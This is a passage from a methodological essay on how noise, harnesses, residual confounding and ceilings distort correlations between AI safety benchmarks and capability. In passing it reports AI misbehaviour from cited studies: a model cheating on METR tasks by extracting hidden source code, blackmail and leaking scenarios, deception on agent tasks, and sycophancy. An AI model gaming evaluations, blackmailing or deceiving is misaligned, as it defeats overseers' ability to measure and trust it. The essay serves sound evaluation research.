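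The misalignment scenarios are different because they have only two parts, blackmail and leaking, and the 0.70 measures how well those two agree. A model's score on one kind of scenario is therefore only a moderate guide to its score on another. Rerunning the same scenarios, however, would give nearly the same scores. Over each model's 100 decisions, the median standard error is 4 points, against a standard deviation of 26 points between models, which implies a reliability of about 0.98.

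Which reliability figure to use depends on what the score is meant to represent. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose treating a feature of the test as noise if the reported result doesn't name it and its variants are interchangeable, and otherwise as part of what the score means. The reliability is 0.98 for a claim about these particular blackmail and leaking scenarios, but at most 0.70 for a claim about misalignment in general, because real situations vary more than two fictional ones.

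Repeat runs capture noise that a split-half analysis of one run misses. If researchers run every model K times, the reliability of the average is 1 − MSW/MSB, where MSW is the average variance between runs of the same model and MSB is K times the variance between the models' averages. If a single run has a reliability of 0.7, averaging three runs raises it to 0.88. Wang and colleagues had only one run per model, so they could not estimate this noise. They single out τ²-bench, where another program plays the customer, as the test whose noise they cannot bound at all.

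Rewording the prompt is a third way. Li and Ni gave 15 open models the 2,365 questions of ARC-Easy, a school science test, using four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options. They estimated how reliably one of these 16 versions measures each question's difficulty, and the reliability was 0.65 or lower for every model.

They also compared prompts with and without two solved examples. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without the examples but trailed it by 16.6 with them. Llama's drop disappeared when the examples were given as earlier turns of a conversation, so it reflected the prompt format rather than a lack of science knowledge.

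### Errors that split halves don't reveal

Both halves of a test go through the same harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and records its answers. If the harness raises or lowers a model's score, it does so in both halves, so the two scores agree even though both are wrong.

On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Across six settings for reasoning effort, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the first harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the second.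 A split-half analysis within either harness would not have revealed the difference between them.

ARC Prize's Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while its Provider Adapter measures a model with the tools its developer built for it, so comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Part of that gap comes from the harness, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain from retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations.

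A harness changes the correlation only when it shifts some models' scores more than others. When each model runs in its own developer's harness, models from the same family share the same error. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found unequal shifts in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent identical questions to seven systems through the programming interface and the ordinary chat window, five times each. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the programming interface, but the gap varied by system and benchmark. For ChatGPT, it was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

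The rule for scoring an answer can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
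|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The interval in the first row covers the noise from using a limited set of tasks, but it does not come near 270 hours. An analyst who used time horizons as capability scores could therefore report a fairly tight interval for this model and still rank it wrongly in the panel.

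### Errors that two tests have in common

Spearman's formula assumes that the noise in one score is unrelated to the noise in the other. If the two noises correlate at r_E, the formula gains a second term:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_C × R_S) + r_E × √((1 − R_C) × (1 − R_S))

If the true correlation is 0.30, both scores have a reliability of 0.7, and their errors have a correlation (r_E) of 0.5, the true correlation contributes 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the observed correlation and the correlated errors contribute 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The observed correlation is therefore 0.36, higher than the true one.

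When both reliabilities are 0.96, the second term is at most 0.04. That limit doesn't cover errors that affect every question on a test, because split-half reliabilities leave them out. If a model often writes its answers in a form that the scoring software can't read, it loses points on every question of both tests, and the shared weakness looks like a link between safety and capability. On AgentHarm the effect would be the opposite, because a model that fails to produce valid tool calls counts as safe.

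To detect effects of the test method, psychologists measure several concepts with several methods each and check whether tests that share only a method agree too closely. Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to language models and found that benchmarks with the same score format or task structure sometimes correlated more strongly with one another than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept did.

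Ren and colleagues found that, among chat models, TruthfulQA scores correlate far more strongly with capability when the model picks from given answers than when it writes its own. Many of their capability tests are also multiple-choice, so the shared format may explain part of the difference. The written version also gives credit for noncommittal answers, which may contribute too.

A shared grader could also account for some of the correlation between two safety scores. In the study by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI models graded both AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, whose adjusted correlation was 0.72. Regrading the jailbreak answers with a Gemini model gave nearly the same scores (a correlation of 0.98). For AgentHarm, Gemini judged how often each model refused. This refusal rate correlated with the AgentHarm score at only 0.69, partly because it measures something other than task completion.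 Replacing the AgentHarm score with the refusal rate lowered the correlation with the jailbreak test only from 0.72 to 0.67, so the shared grader probably explains little of it.

### How certain is the capability score?

Analysts also estimate the capability score from the models being compared. Principal component analysis finds a first component even in random data, so when there are few models, a first component that captures much of the variance may be weak evidence of general capability.

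Wang and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on five scores (R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent, AgentHarm, MMLU and GPQA) for the 18 models that had all five. When they shuffled the columns, which destroys any real relation between the scores, the first component still had a median variance of 1.71 out of a total of 5, or 34%. Under Horn's parallel analysis, a standard test, a component is kept only if its variance exceeds nearly all those from random data of the same size. The threshold here was 2.18. The first component of the ranked scores had a variance of 2.04, or 40.8%, so no component passed. With unranked scores, the variance was 2.44, or 48.7%. Wang and colleagues therefore make no claim about an underlying factor.

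The loadings, which are the correlations between each test and their component, were unstable too. Removing Meta's three models changed AgentHarm's loading from +0.33 to −0.10. MMLU's loading was 0.42 with the scores that developers had published and 0.74 when Wang and colleagues tested every model with the same questions and prompts. They had planned to accept the analysis only if this loading reached 0.6, so they would have rejected an analysis based on the published scores.

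The component that Ren and colleagues use is more reliable. With 26 models and 12 tests, the first component of random scores would explain less than a quarter of the variance, far below the 70.8% that theirs explains. Their tests also correlate strongly with one another, so moderate changes to the weights barely change how the models rank.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough reliability for this capability score if we treat each test as part of a longer test. The reliability of k tests with an average correlation of r is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is 0.96 for 12 tests with r = 0.675. Two tests with the same correlation would have a reliability of only 0.81. The average of MMLU and GPQA can therefore be a fairly noisy measure of general capability even though each test alone has a reliability of at least 0.96, because noise here includes everything particular to one test.

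A little noise in the scores can be enough to move a benchmark across the 40% line. Discrim-Eval, which tests for bias in decisions, has an observed correlation of 0.332 with capability. If its reliability were 0.72 and the capability score's were 0.96, the true correlation would be 0.40.

### Correcting for attenuation

Dividing the observed correlation by √(R_C × R_S) reverses the shrinkage and turns the 0.36 in the first example back into 0.45. But the correction adds no information. With 26 models, the 95% interval around 0.36 runs from −0.05 to 0.66. Dividing both ends by 0.79 gives −0.06 to 0.83, which is wider and still includes zero. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the reliabilities as known.

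Reliabilities are estimates, and if they are too low, the corrected correlation is too high. It can even exceed 1, the maximum for any correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.60 with estimated reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 1.10. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares correlations between questionnaire scales in language models and in people, had to cap corrected values beyond ±1 at that limit. The reliabilities of short subscales were underestimated, so the correction raised the human correlations more than it should have.

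Li and Ni used two training runs to correlate two measures of how difficult an image is for a model to learn, within each of 100 classes of images. The standard correction for noise gave a value beyond ±1 in 70 of the classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Li and Ni also prove that the correction's expected squared error is infinite, even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs, because an estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

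Their alternative corrects the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero. It then divides by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. They tested it in simulations with a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2.

| Units compared | Squared error without correction | Squared error with their rule | Share of runs in which the rule declines to correct |
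|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 12% |

Safety benchmarks are usually more reliable than 0.2, so the rule would prevent a correction less often for them. With 26 models and two runs each, the rule requires an estimated reliability of at least about 0.40. In the first example, where the estimated reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the upper ends would be about 0.94 and 0.82, and the corrected correlation would be 0.41 instead of 0.45.

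Reliability can also be used to check whether noise explains a low correlation, without correcting the correlation itself. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tested whether irrelevant text in a prompt disrupts different models on the same questions, and found correlations between models near zero. On MMLU-Pro the reliabilities were at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have shown up as 0.22 or more, and noise in the scores alone could not explain the result. The same argument is weaker across 26 models, because sampling error alone can turn a true 0.30 into zero.

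For most of the tests that Wang and colleagues ran, correcting for question noise would change almost nothing. The misalignment scenarios are the exception, and their reliability is poorly known. Scores on the two halves of these scenarios correlate at 0.54 across 22 models, with a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.78, which implies a reliability between 0.27 and 0.88. Across 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail or leaking. Correcting for noise in the safety score alone changes this to −0.47 if the reliability is 0.88 and to −0.85 if it is 0.27. An analyst who corrects for noise should therefore report the observed correlation, the reliabilities and the number of cases beside the corrected value, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does.

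## Why does adjusting for capability leave some capability behind?

Two safety scores may correlate only because both track capability. An analyst can control for a capability score by computing a partial correlation, but this removes only the capability that the score captures. The rest still affects both safety scores and can make them look directly related. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding.

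### A link made only of capability

Suppose that two safety tests each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and share nothing else. They then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and adjusting for true capability would bring this to exactly zero. But the analyst has only a measured capability score, with reliability λ. If a is a test's correlation with true capability, noise lowers its correlation with the measured score to a√λ. Putting these values into the formula for the partial correlation gives

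r = (a² − λa²) / (1 − λa²) = a²(1 − λ) / (1 − λa²)

For a = 0.8 and λ = 0.8, this is 0.128 / 0.488, or about 0.26 instead of 0. A reliability of 0.8 is realistic for an average of two capability tests.

The table shows how often a test at the 5% level would call this false link significant, using the same normal approximation as before.

| Reliability of the capability score | Adjusted correlation (should be 0) | 20 models | 40 models | 200 models |
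|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 6% | 8% | 21% |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 9% | 15% | 57% |
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 19% | 36% | 96% |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 53% | 87% | over 99% |

At a reliability of 0.80, a test on 20 models will usually detect nothing, while a test on 200 models will almost always report a link that does not exist. Adding models narrows the confidence interval around 0.26 rather than zero, so the false finding looks more certain.

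If one test improves with capability and the other gets worse, the leftover correlation is −0.26. Noise in a control variable can therefore create a link, hide a real one or reverse its sign. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*, a simulation study in epidemiology, reports bias in both directions and attributes any extra significant results to this bias, not to greater statistical power.

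### Residualized scores still favour stronger models

The same problem affects residualized safety scores. With all scores standardised, the fitted slope on the measured capability score is a√λ. Subtracting the prediction leaves a covariance of a(1 − λ) with true capability and a standard deviation of √(1 − λa²). The correlation between the residualized score and true capability is therefore

a(1 − λ) / √(1 − λa²)

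which is 0.16 / 0.699, or 0.23, in the example. A model two standard deviations above average in true capability gets a residualized score 0.46 standard deviations above average, and one equally far below gets a score 0.46 below. The adjustment should have removed this gap. If safety falls with capability, the bias runs the other way and favours weaker models.

Plotting the residualized scores against the capability score won't reveal the problem, because least squares makes their correlation exactly zero. Noise in the capability score has an opposite effect that hides the advantage stronger models still have. In the example, the residualized score correlates at −0.46 with that noise, so a model that was unlucky on the capability tests looks safer than it is.

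### False positives in simulations, and a reply

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days on which people rated the heat on a seven-point scale, with a reliability of 0.40. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the heat ratings lowered this only to 0.33, while adjusting for the recorded temperature lowered it to −0.02. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the false link remained after adjustment for the ratings 92% of the time.

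They then calculated false positive rates for conditions typical of different sciences. The correlation in the table is the true control variable's correlation with both the predictor and the outcome, and the reliability applies to both the predictor and the control.

| Sample size | Correlation with the control variable | False positives at reliability 0.4 | At reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
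| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rates should all be 5%. The most extreme ones come from samples of thousands, far larger than any panel of language models. With 20 to 40 models, ordinary sampling error is usually the bigger problem, unless capability affects both scores very strongly or the capability score measures capability poorly.

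Researchers who report only estimates and intervals, without significance tests, are misled too. In one example, the true partial correlation is 0.01, the sample size is 100 and the reliabilities are 0.4. The average estimate is 0.22, and 95% of the estimates lie between 0.02 and 0.40.

Westfall and Yarkoni show that two noisy measures of the same trait can easily each predict an outcome after adjustment for the other, so this result doesn't prove that two tests measure different things. With reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 between trait and outcome, and 300 cases, both measures appear separately useful more than 65% of the time. Someone could likewise conclude that two safety benchmarks measure different traits because each predicts how models behave in deployment after adjustment for the other, even if both measure the same trait.

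They also reported that false positives are most common at moderate reliability and fall again when reliability is very low. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern comes from giving the predictor and the control the same reliability. At very low reliability, the predictor is then too noisy to correlate with anything. If only the control is noisy, the false partial correlation always shrinks as the control's reliability rises, as in the formula above. The main result still holds, including the growth of false positives with sample size. For model panels, a more reliable capability score therefore always reduces this bias, as long as the safety scores stay the same.

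### Noise and missing abilities

A capability score can measure capability imperfectly because its results are noisy or because its tests omit a relevant ability. Repeated runs or more questions of the same kind reduce the noise, but they don't measure the omitted ability. For residual confounding, λ should therefore be the squared correlation between the capability score and whatever ability affects the safety scores. A split-half analysis estimates only the capability score's internal consistency.

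The difference can be large. If λ were 0.96, MMLU's split-half reliability, the false link in the example would be only 0.07. But neither MMLU nor GPQA involves using tools, and their average correlates with success on the retail tasks at only 0.60. If success on those tasks perfectly measured the ability that matters for agent safety, λ would be 0.60², or 0.36, and the false link would be 0.53. This overstates the problem, since the retail results come from a single noisy run, but it shows that a high split-half reliability doesn't ensure a small false link.

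Nutrition researchers face the same difficulty when people report what they eat. Zoh and colleagues compare reproducible but inaccurate dietary data to a mismarked measuring tape, which gives the same wrong length every time. In psychology, *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes a dispute over correcting correlations for unreliable measurement. Schmidt and Hunter treat the corrected value as the true correlation between the underlying traits, while Borsboom and Mellenbergh object that this assumes the test measures the intended trait.

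The obvious answer is to add a test of tool use, but the test has to measure the ability to plan and finish a task. In a pilot, Wang and colleagues found that the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of calls to software functions, rewarded strict call syntax, which is only a small part of that ability.

### Wang and colleagues' results after adjustment

The top row of the table shows how the average of MMLU and GPQA correlates with each outside criterion. The other rows show partial correlations after adjusting for that average, based on 19 to 21 models.

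| | Success on retail tasks | Avoiding blackmail or leaking | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, not adjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

The correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety is by far the largest at 0.72, though its interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97) when whole developers are resampled. Noise in the capability score is unlikely to explain it, because capability hardly correlates with jailbreak safety. Shared content is a more likely explanation, since both tests score compliance with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that two tests of one behaviour agree, not that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

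The researchers checked whether independent readers would see the same overlap. They gave seven language models neutral descriptions of the tests and had them sort the tests into "harm blocking", "risk recognition" and a decoy category for task success. All seven put both AgentHarm and the jailbreak test under harm blocking. This is modest support, because the researchers wrote the categories after seeing the results.

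A tendency to refuse everything could also produce the link. One test of this used harmless prompts that look dangerous. Across 17 models, AgentHarm safety had an adjusted correlation of only 0.01 with answering these prompts. This is evidence against blanket refusal, but 17 models are too few to rule it out.

The safety scores had no significant correlation with success on the retail tasks, but the intervals are too wide to show independence. When Wang and colleagues resampled developers, the interval was −0.79 to 0.23 for AgentHarm, −0.62 to 0.41 for R-Judge specificity and −0.28 to 0.62 for InjecAgent. The retail test also has only 40 tasks, so a model that succeeds on half of them has a standard error of about eight percentage points. This noise makes any real correlation look smaller.

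Tool-use skill that MMLU and GPQA don't measure should raise retail success and lower AgentHarm safety, because a competent agent finishes more of a harmful task. The estimate of −0.23 has the expected sign, but it may be due to chance. Residual confounding can also hide a real link. If unmeasured skills lower a correlation while a shared safety property raises it, the two effects can cancel and leave an estimate near zero.

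### A study in which adjustment removed nearly everything

Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, tested 45 open models that read images of documents on 13 tasks, such as transcribing a page, extracting names and answering questions about a table. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09 after adjustment for general ability, measured as a model's mean score on the remaining tasks.

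Gabburo and colleagues conclude that the tasks are largely independent once general quality is removed, but a single shared ability would also produce a fall of this size. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.66 through general ability alone, the mean of the other 11 tasks would have a reliability of 0.955. The formula for the false link would then give a leftover correlation of 0.08, close to the observed average of 0.09. The low average alone therefore can't show whether the unshared part of each task score is a distinct skill or just noise.

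After the adjustment for capability, the seven pairs of tasks of the same type, such as two kinds of transcription, still had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the other 71 pairs. A permutation test gave p = 0.009 for this difference, but the test treats the pairs as independent even though they all use the same 45 models.

How far a correlation falls after adjustment depends on how much the control variable has in common with the tests. Gabburo and colleagues built their control variable from the same benchmark, so it captured almost everything the tasks shared. Wang and colleagues used a score that comes from different kinds of tests and is barely related to some of the safety scores, so adjusting for it removed little.

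Adjusting for a control variable can also remove more than capability. A Qwen model wrote the reference answers for the document benchmark, and Qwen models score 7.8 points higher than others of the same size. Gabburo and colleagues attribute part of this gap to Qwen models writing in a style similar to the reference answers. Adjusting for the mean score removes the effect of that similarity along with the effect of ability. Likewise, adjusting for a capability score built partly from tests of refusal or instruction following could remove some of the safety that researchers want to measure.

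### Remedies, and what they need with about 30 models

The simplest remedy is to measure capability more accurately. Averaging 12 tests instead of two raises the capability score's reliability from 0.81 to 0.96, which lowers the false link in the example from 0.25 to 0.07 without any statistical correction. This works only if the tests cover the abilities that affect the safety scores.

**Errors-in-variables regression** corrects for noise whose size the analyst already knows. It subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the capability score before fitting the line. For a partial correlation between two safety scores S and Y, this means dividing by the reliability wherever the capability score C enters twice:

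r_corrected = (r(S,Y) − r(S,C)·r(Y,C)/λ) / √((1 − r(S,C)²/λ) × (1 − r(Y,C)²/λ))

In the example, r(S,C)·r(Y,C) is 0.512. Dividing by λ = 0.8 gives 0.64, which cancels the raw correlation exactly. The method assumes that λ is correct and that the noise is unrelated to everything else.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. By a standard large-sample approximation, the standard error in the example with 30 models rises from 0.17 to 0.29, so the corrected estimate would need nearly three times as many models to be as precise as the uncorrected one.

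Correcting each model's residualized scores before correlating them doesn't work. Dividing the slope by λ removes the average advantage of stronger models, but it also adds more of the capability score's noise to both scores. In the example, the corrected scores would correlate at 0.31, which is worse than the uncorrected 0.26.

**Simulation–extrapolation (SIMEX)** also needs to know how large the noise is, but it can correct almost any statistic, including a rank correlation:

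1. Add simulated noise to the capability scores, so that the total noise variance is, say, double or triple the original.
2. Recompute the adjusted correlation many times at each noise level and average the results.
3. Fit a curve to the averages and extend it back to the point where there would be no noise.

In the example, the adjusted correlation is 0.26 with the original noise, 0.37 with double the noise variance and 0.43 with triple. A quadratic curve through these points gives 0.10 at zero noise, which removes more than half of the false correlation. The correct curve here is a ratio of two linear functions, which would give exactly zero. But this ratio can take extreme values when its denominator is near zero, and estimates from 30 models are noisy enough for this to happen.

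An analyst can use a second capability measure in place of a known reliability, λ. If C₁ and C₂ measure the same ability with unrelated errors, the analyst replaces r(S,C)·r(Y,C)/λ in the numerator with r(S,C₁)·r(Y,C₂)/r(C₁,C₂), because the correlation between the two measures shows how much true capability they share. Economists call the second measure an instrument. Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, had two Claude models rate how much AI could help with various work tasks. In an analysis of 53,837 observations, using one set of ratings as an instrument for the other raised the estimated link between the ratings and wages from 0.080 to 0.100.

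If two capability tests correlate at 0.675 across 30 models, the first-stage F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, would be about 23. By a common rule of thumb, it should be at least 10. Among frontier models of similar capability, the correlation might be only 0.4, and F would fall to about 5.

It is harder to find measures whose errors are unrelated. The two Claude models' ratings correlated at 0.77, but those of Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini correlated at only 0.41. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. It is at least as plausible that they make worse ones, because related models may agree partly through shared mistakes, which the method would treat as accurate measurement. MMLU and GPQA both test academic knowledge, so using one as an instrument for the other wouldn't adjust for skill at tool use.

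**Latent-variable models** estimate true capability from several tests at once and adjust for that estimate while accounting for its uncertainty. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend them and illustrate the difference they make with data from 604 people who took two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' measures of the same trait often each seemed to predict behaviour independently of the other. For three traits that theory treats as identical in both questionnaires, this almost never happened in the latent-variable models.

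With 26 language models and 12 capability tests, even a statistical model with one latent ability has 12 loadings and 12 noise variances to estimate, nearly one parameter per language model. Assuming that all the tests are equally good measures leaves far fewer parameters to estimate, but it comes close to averaging the tests and correcting for a known reliability. The latent ability is also only what the chosen tests have in common, so it can't include a skill that none of them requires.

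### How unreliable would the capability score have to be?

Because the reliability is uncertain, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values. The corrected partial correlation reaches zero when its numerator does, at

λ* = r(S,C) × r(Y,C) / r(S,Y)

In the earlier example, the safety score and the outcome correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with capability. The ordinary partial correlation is 0.22, and λ* is 0.49 / 0.6, or 0.82.

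| Assumed reliability | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | −0.33 |

A capability score made from two tests, with a reliability of about 0.81, could therefore account for the whole adjusted correlation. At a reliability of 0.70, the correction produces a fairly strong negative correlation. Below about 0.61, it gives values beyond −1, so a reliability that low is incompatible with the three observed correlations. These are only point estimates, and with 26 models the interval around 0.22 includes zero even before any correction.

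By contrast, noise in the capability score can't plausibly explain the link between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak safety. AgentHarm safety correlates at about 0.11 with GPQA, and jailbreak safety at 0.08 with the capability average. The panels differ slightly, but these values give a λ* of about 0.01.

After adjusting for measured capability, AgentHarm and jailbreak safety still correlate at 0.72. For an omitted ability unrelated to measured capability to explain all of that, its correlations with the two safety scores would have to multiply to 0.72, for example 0.85 with each. For comparison, the capability average's strongest correlation with any of the outside criteria is 0.60, with success on retail tasks. An omitted ability that correlated at 0.60 with both safety scores would lower their adjusted correlation only to 0.56. If the adjusted correlation were instead 0.17, the lower end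 of the developer-resampled interval, correlations of just 0.41 with each score would be enough to explain all of it.

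## What if safety does not rise or fall steadily with capability?

Even with a perfectly accurate capability score, an analyst who assumes that safety rises or falls steadily with capability can miss a strong relationship between them. Suppose five models at capability levels 1 to 5 have safety scores of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Each safety score is the squared distance from level 3, so capability completely determines safety. But the Spearman correlation is exactly 0, because the fall in safety from level 1 to level 3 cancels the rise from level 3 to level 5.

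Spearman correlation works for any steady rise or fall, even a curved one, but not for a relationship that changes direction. In that case, the coefficient depends on how many models lie on each side of the turning point. In this example, the three weakest models alone would give −1, and the three strongest alone would give +1.

A correlation near zero can mean that capability doesn't matter or that its effect changes direction. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), the correlation between capability rank and the rate of misaligned messages was −0.07 across 12 frontier models running simulated businesses. The paper concludes that capability does not predict misalignment in this setting, and two analyses of pairs of models support that. But by the Bonett–Wright formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.62 to 0.53. Even a correlation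 of exactly zero could occur if misalignment peaked among models of middling ability.

### A high correlation with almost no slope

In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) sent 1,128 harmful requests to 19 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and combined ten measures into an overall safety score. In the DeepSeek-R1 series, which has seven sizes from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, the score rose at every step, so its Spearman correlation with size is +1. Yet it rose only from 41.97 to 42.30 between 14 billion and 70 billion parameters, a fivefold increase in size.

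A safety score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) separates a safe robot plan into two parts: whether the plan would work and whether the model tries to avoid the danger. Across 18 open models, the ability to make workable plans improved strongly with size. The rate at which models tried to avoid danger stayed between 38% and 57%, and it rose only 0.17 times as steeply with size (95% interval 0.05 to 0.34). Larger models still produced safe plans more often, mainly because they planned better.

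### What a straight line does to a bend

Residualized safety scores usually come from a straight-line fit, which fails when the relationship between safety and capability isn't linear. Suppose eight models have capability scores from 1 to 8, and safety is 0 for the four weakest models, then rises by one point per level. The least-squares line is −1.43 + 0.595 × capability.

| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
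|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted by the line | −0.83 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 2.14 | 2.74 | 3.33 |
| Residualized score | +0.83 | +0.24 | −0.36 | −0.95 | −0.55 | −0.14 | +0.26 | +0.67 |

The weakest model looks safer than expected and the fourth looks less safe, although both scored 0. This problem is not visible in the Pearson correlation (0.92) or the Spearman correlation (0.94).

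If two safety tests bend the same way as capability rises, their residuals from a straight-line fit will be correlated. If each test also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the two tests correlate at 0.90 in a large panel spread evenly over the eight capability levels. Adjusting for capability with a straight line lowers this only to 0.57, when the correct value is 0. Noise in the capability score can create a similar false correlation, but here capability is measured without error, so better measurement would not help.

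The false link can also be negative. Suppose a third test climbs from 0 to 4 over the first five levels and then stays at 4. Without noise, its residuals correlate at −0.91 with those of the first test. This happens because the first test is too hard for weak models and the third is too easy for strong ones, but an analyst could mistake it for a trade-off between two kinds of safety.

### Ceilings and floors

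In the audit by Wang and colleagues, half of the models scored at the ceiling when jailbreak safety was measured with a single template. Using the average of three templates instead raised their main result, the adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, from 0.50 to 0.72. The ceiling probably accounts for part of that difference, but the added templates are also different attacks, which may account for some of it.

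Refusal rates showed a similar ceiling on plainly harmful prompts without a jailbreak. Every model refused between 83% and 100% of them, and the adjusted correlation between these refusal rates and AgentHarm was only 0.24 over 17 models. A ceiling can also affect single questions. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of behaviour under pressure, all 24 models received identical scores on 27 of 904 scenarios, so those scenarios could not contribute to any correlation.

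Where scores hit a ceiling can vary between tasks in the same benchmark. In *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by agents, long tasks often pushed deception rates close to 100% when the setting encouraged deception, so models of different capability scored about the same. Stronger models generally deceived less on tool-use tasks but tended to deceive slightly more on coding tasks. A single correlation across all three kinds of task would mix these patterns together.

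Very low rates of unsafe behaviour often reflect a lack of ability. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-3.5 never followed a misleading hint on 100 hard maths problems, while GPT-5.1 followed it on eight. The paper attributes this to the skill a model needs to argue its way to the wrong answer. On easier questions, GPT-3.5 went along with hints 24% to 32% of the time. A panel that included both models would show sycophancy rising with capability on the hard set, partly because the weaker model lacked the skill to argue for the wrong answer.

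A strong model can also have a harm rate near zero because it gets little done. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, and pairs each harmful task with a harmless twin to distinguish safe models from those that get nothing done. When the only way to reach the goal was harmful, GPT-6.1-sol took it in 0.2% of runs at high reasoning effort, but in 93% of runs it kept going until it reached the step limit. At low effort, it did the harm in 3.6% of runs and completed 83.6% of the harmless twins.

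A model may also look resistant to pressure because it already accepts most claims, leaving few answers for pressure to change. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason that GPT-4.1, which was initially inclined to accept 92.5% of claims, gave in less often than o3 (13% against 18%). Across the six models, the correlation between initial inclination and giving in was only −0.16 (p = 0.77) and came mostly from GPT-4.1, so the test did not confirm the explanation.

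Capability tests have ceilings as well. In one of its two harnesses, GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 at every effort setting. Suppose eight models have true capabilities of 1 to 8 and safety scores equal to their true capabilities, but the capability test tops out at 5. A straight line fitted to the safety and capability test scores then predicts a safety score of 6.29 for each of the four strongest models. The strongest gets a residualized score of +1.71 and the weakest of the four gets −1.29, a difference caused entirely by the test's ceiling.

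### Turns in published results

The best-known reversals come from older models. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, produced eleven such tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested all eleven on four sizes of Google's PaLM model, the largest of which used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept getting worse on four, and improved throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn to do a distracting task that small models can't do and large models can ignore, but they call this speculative and did not test it.

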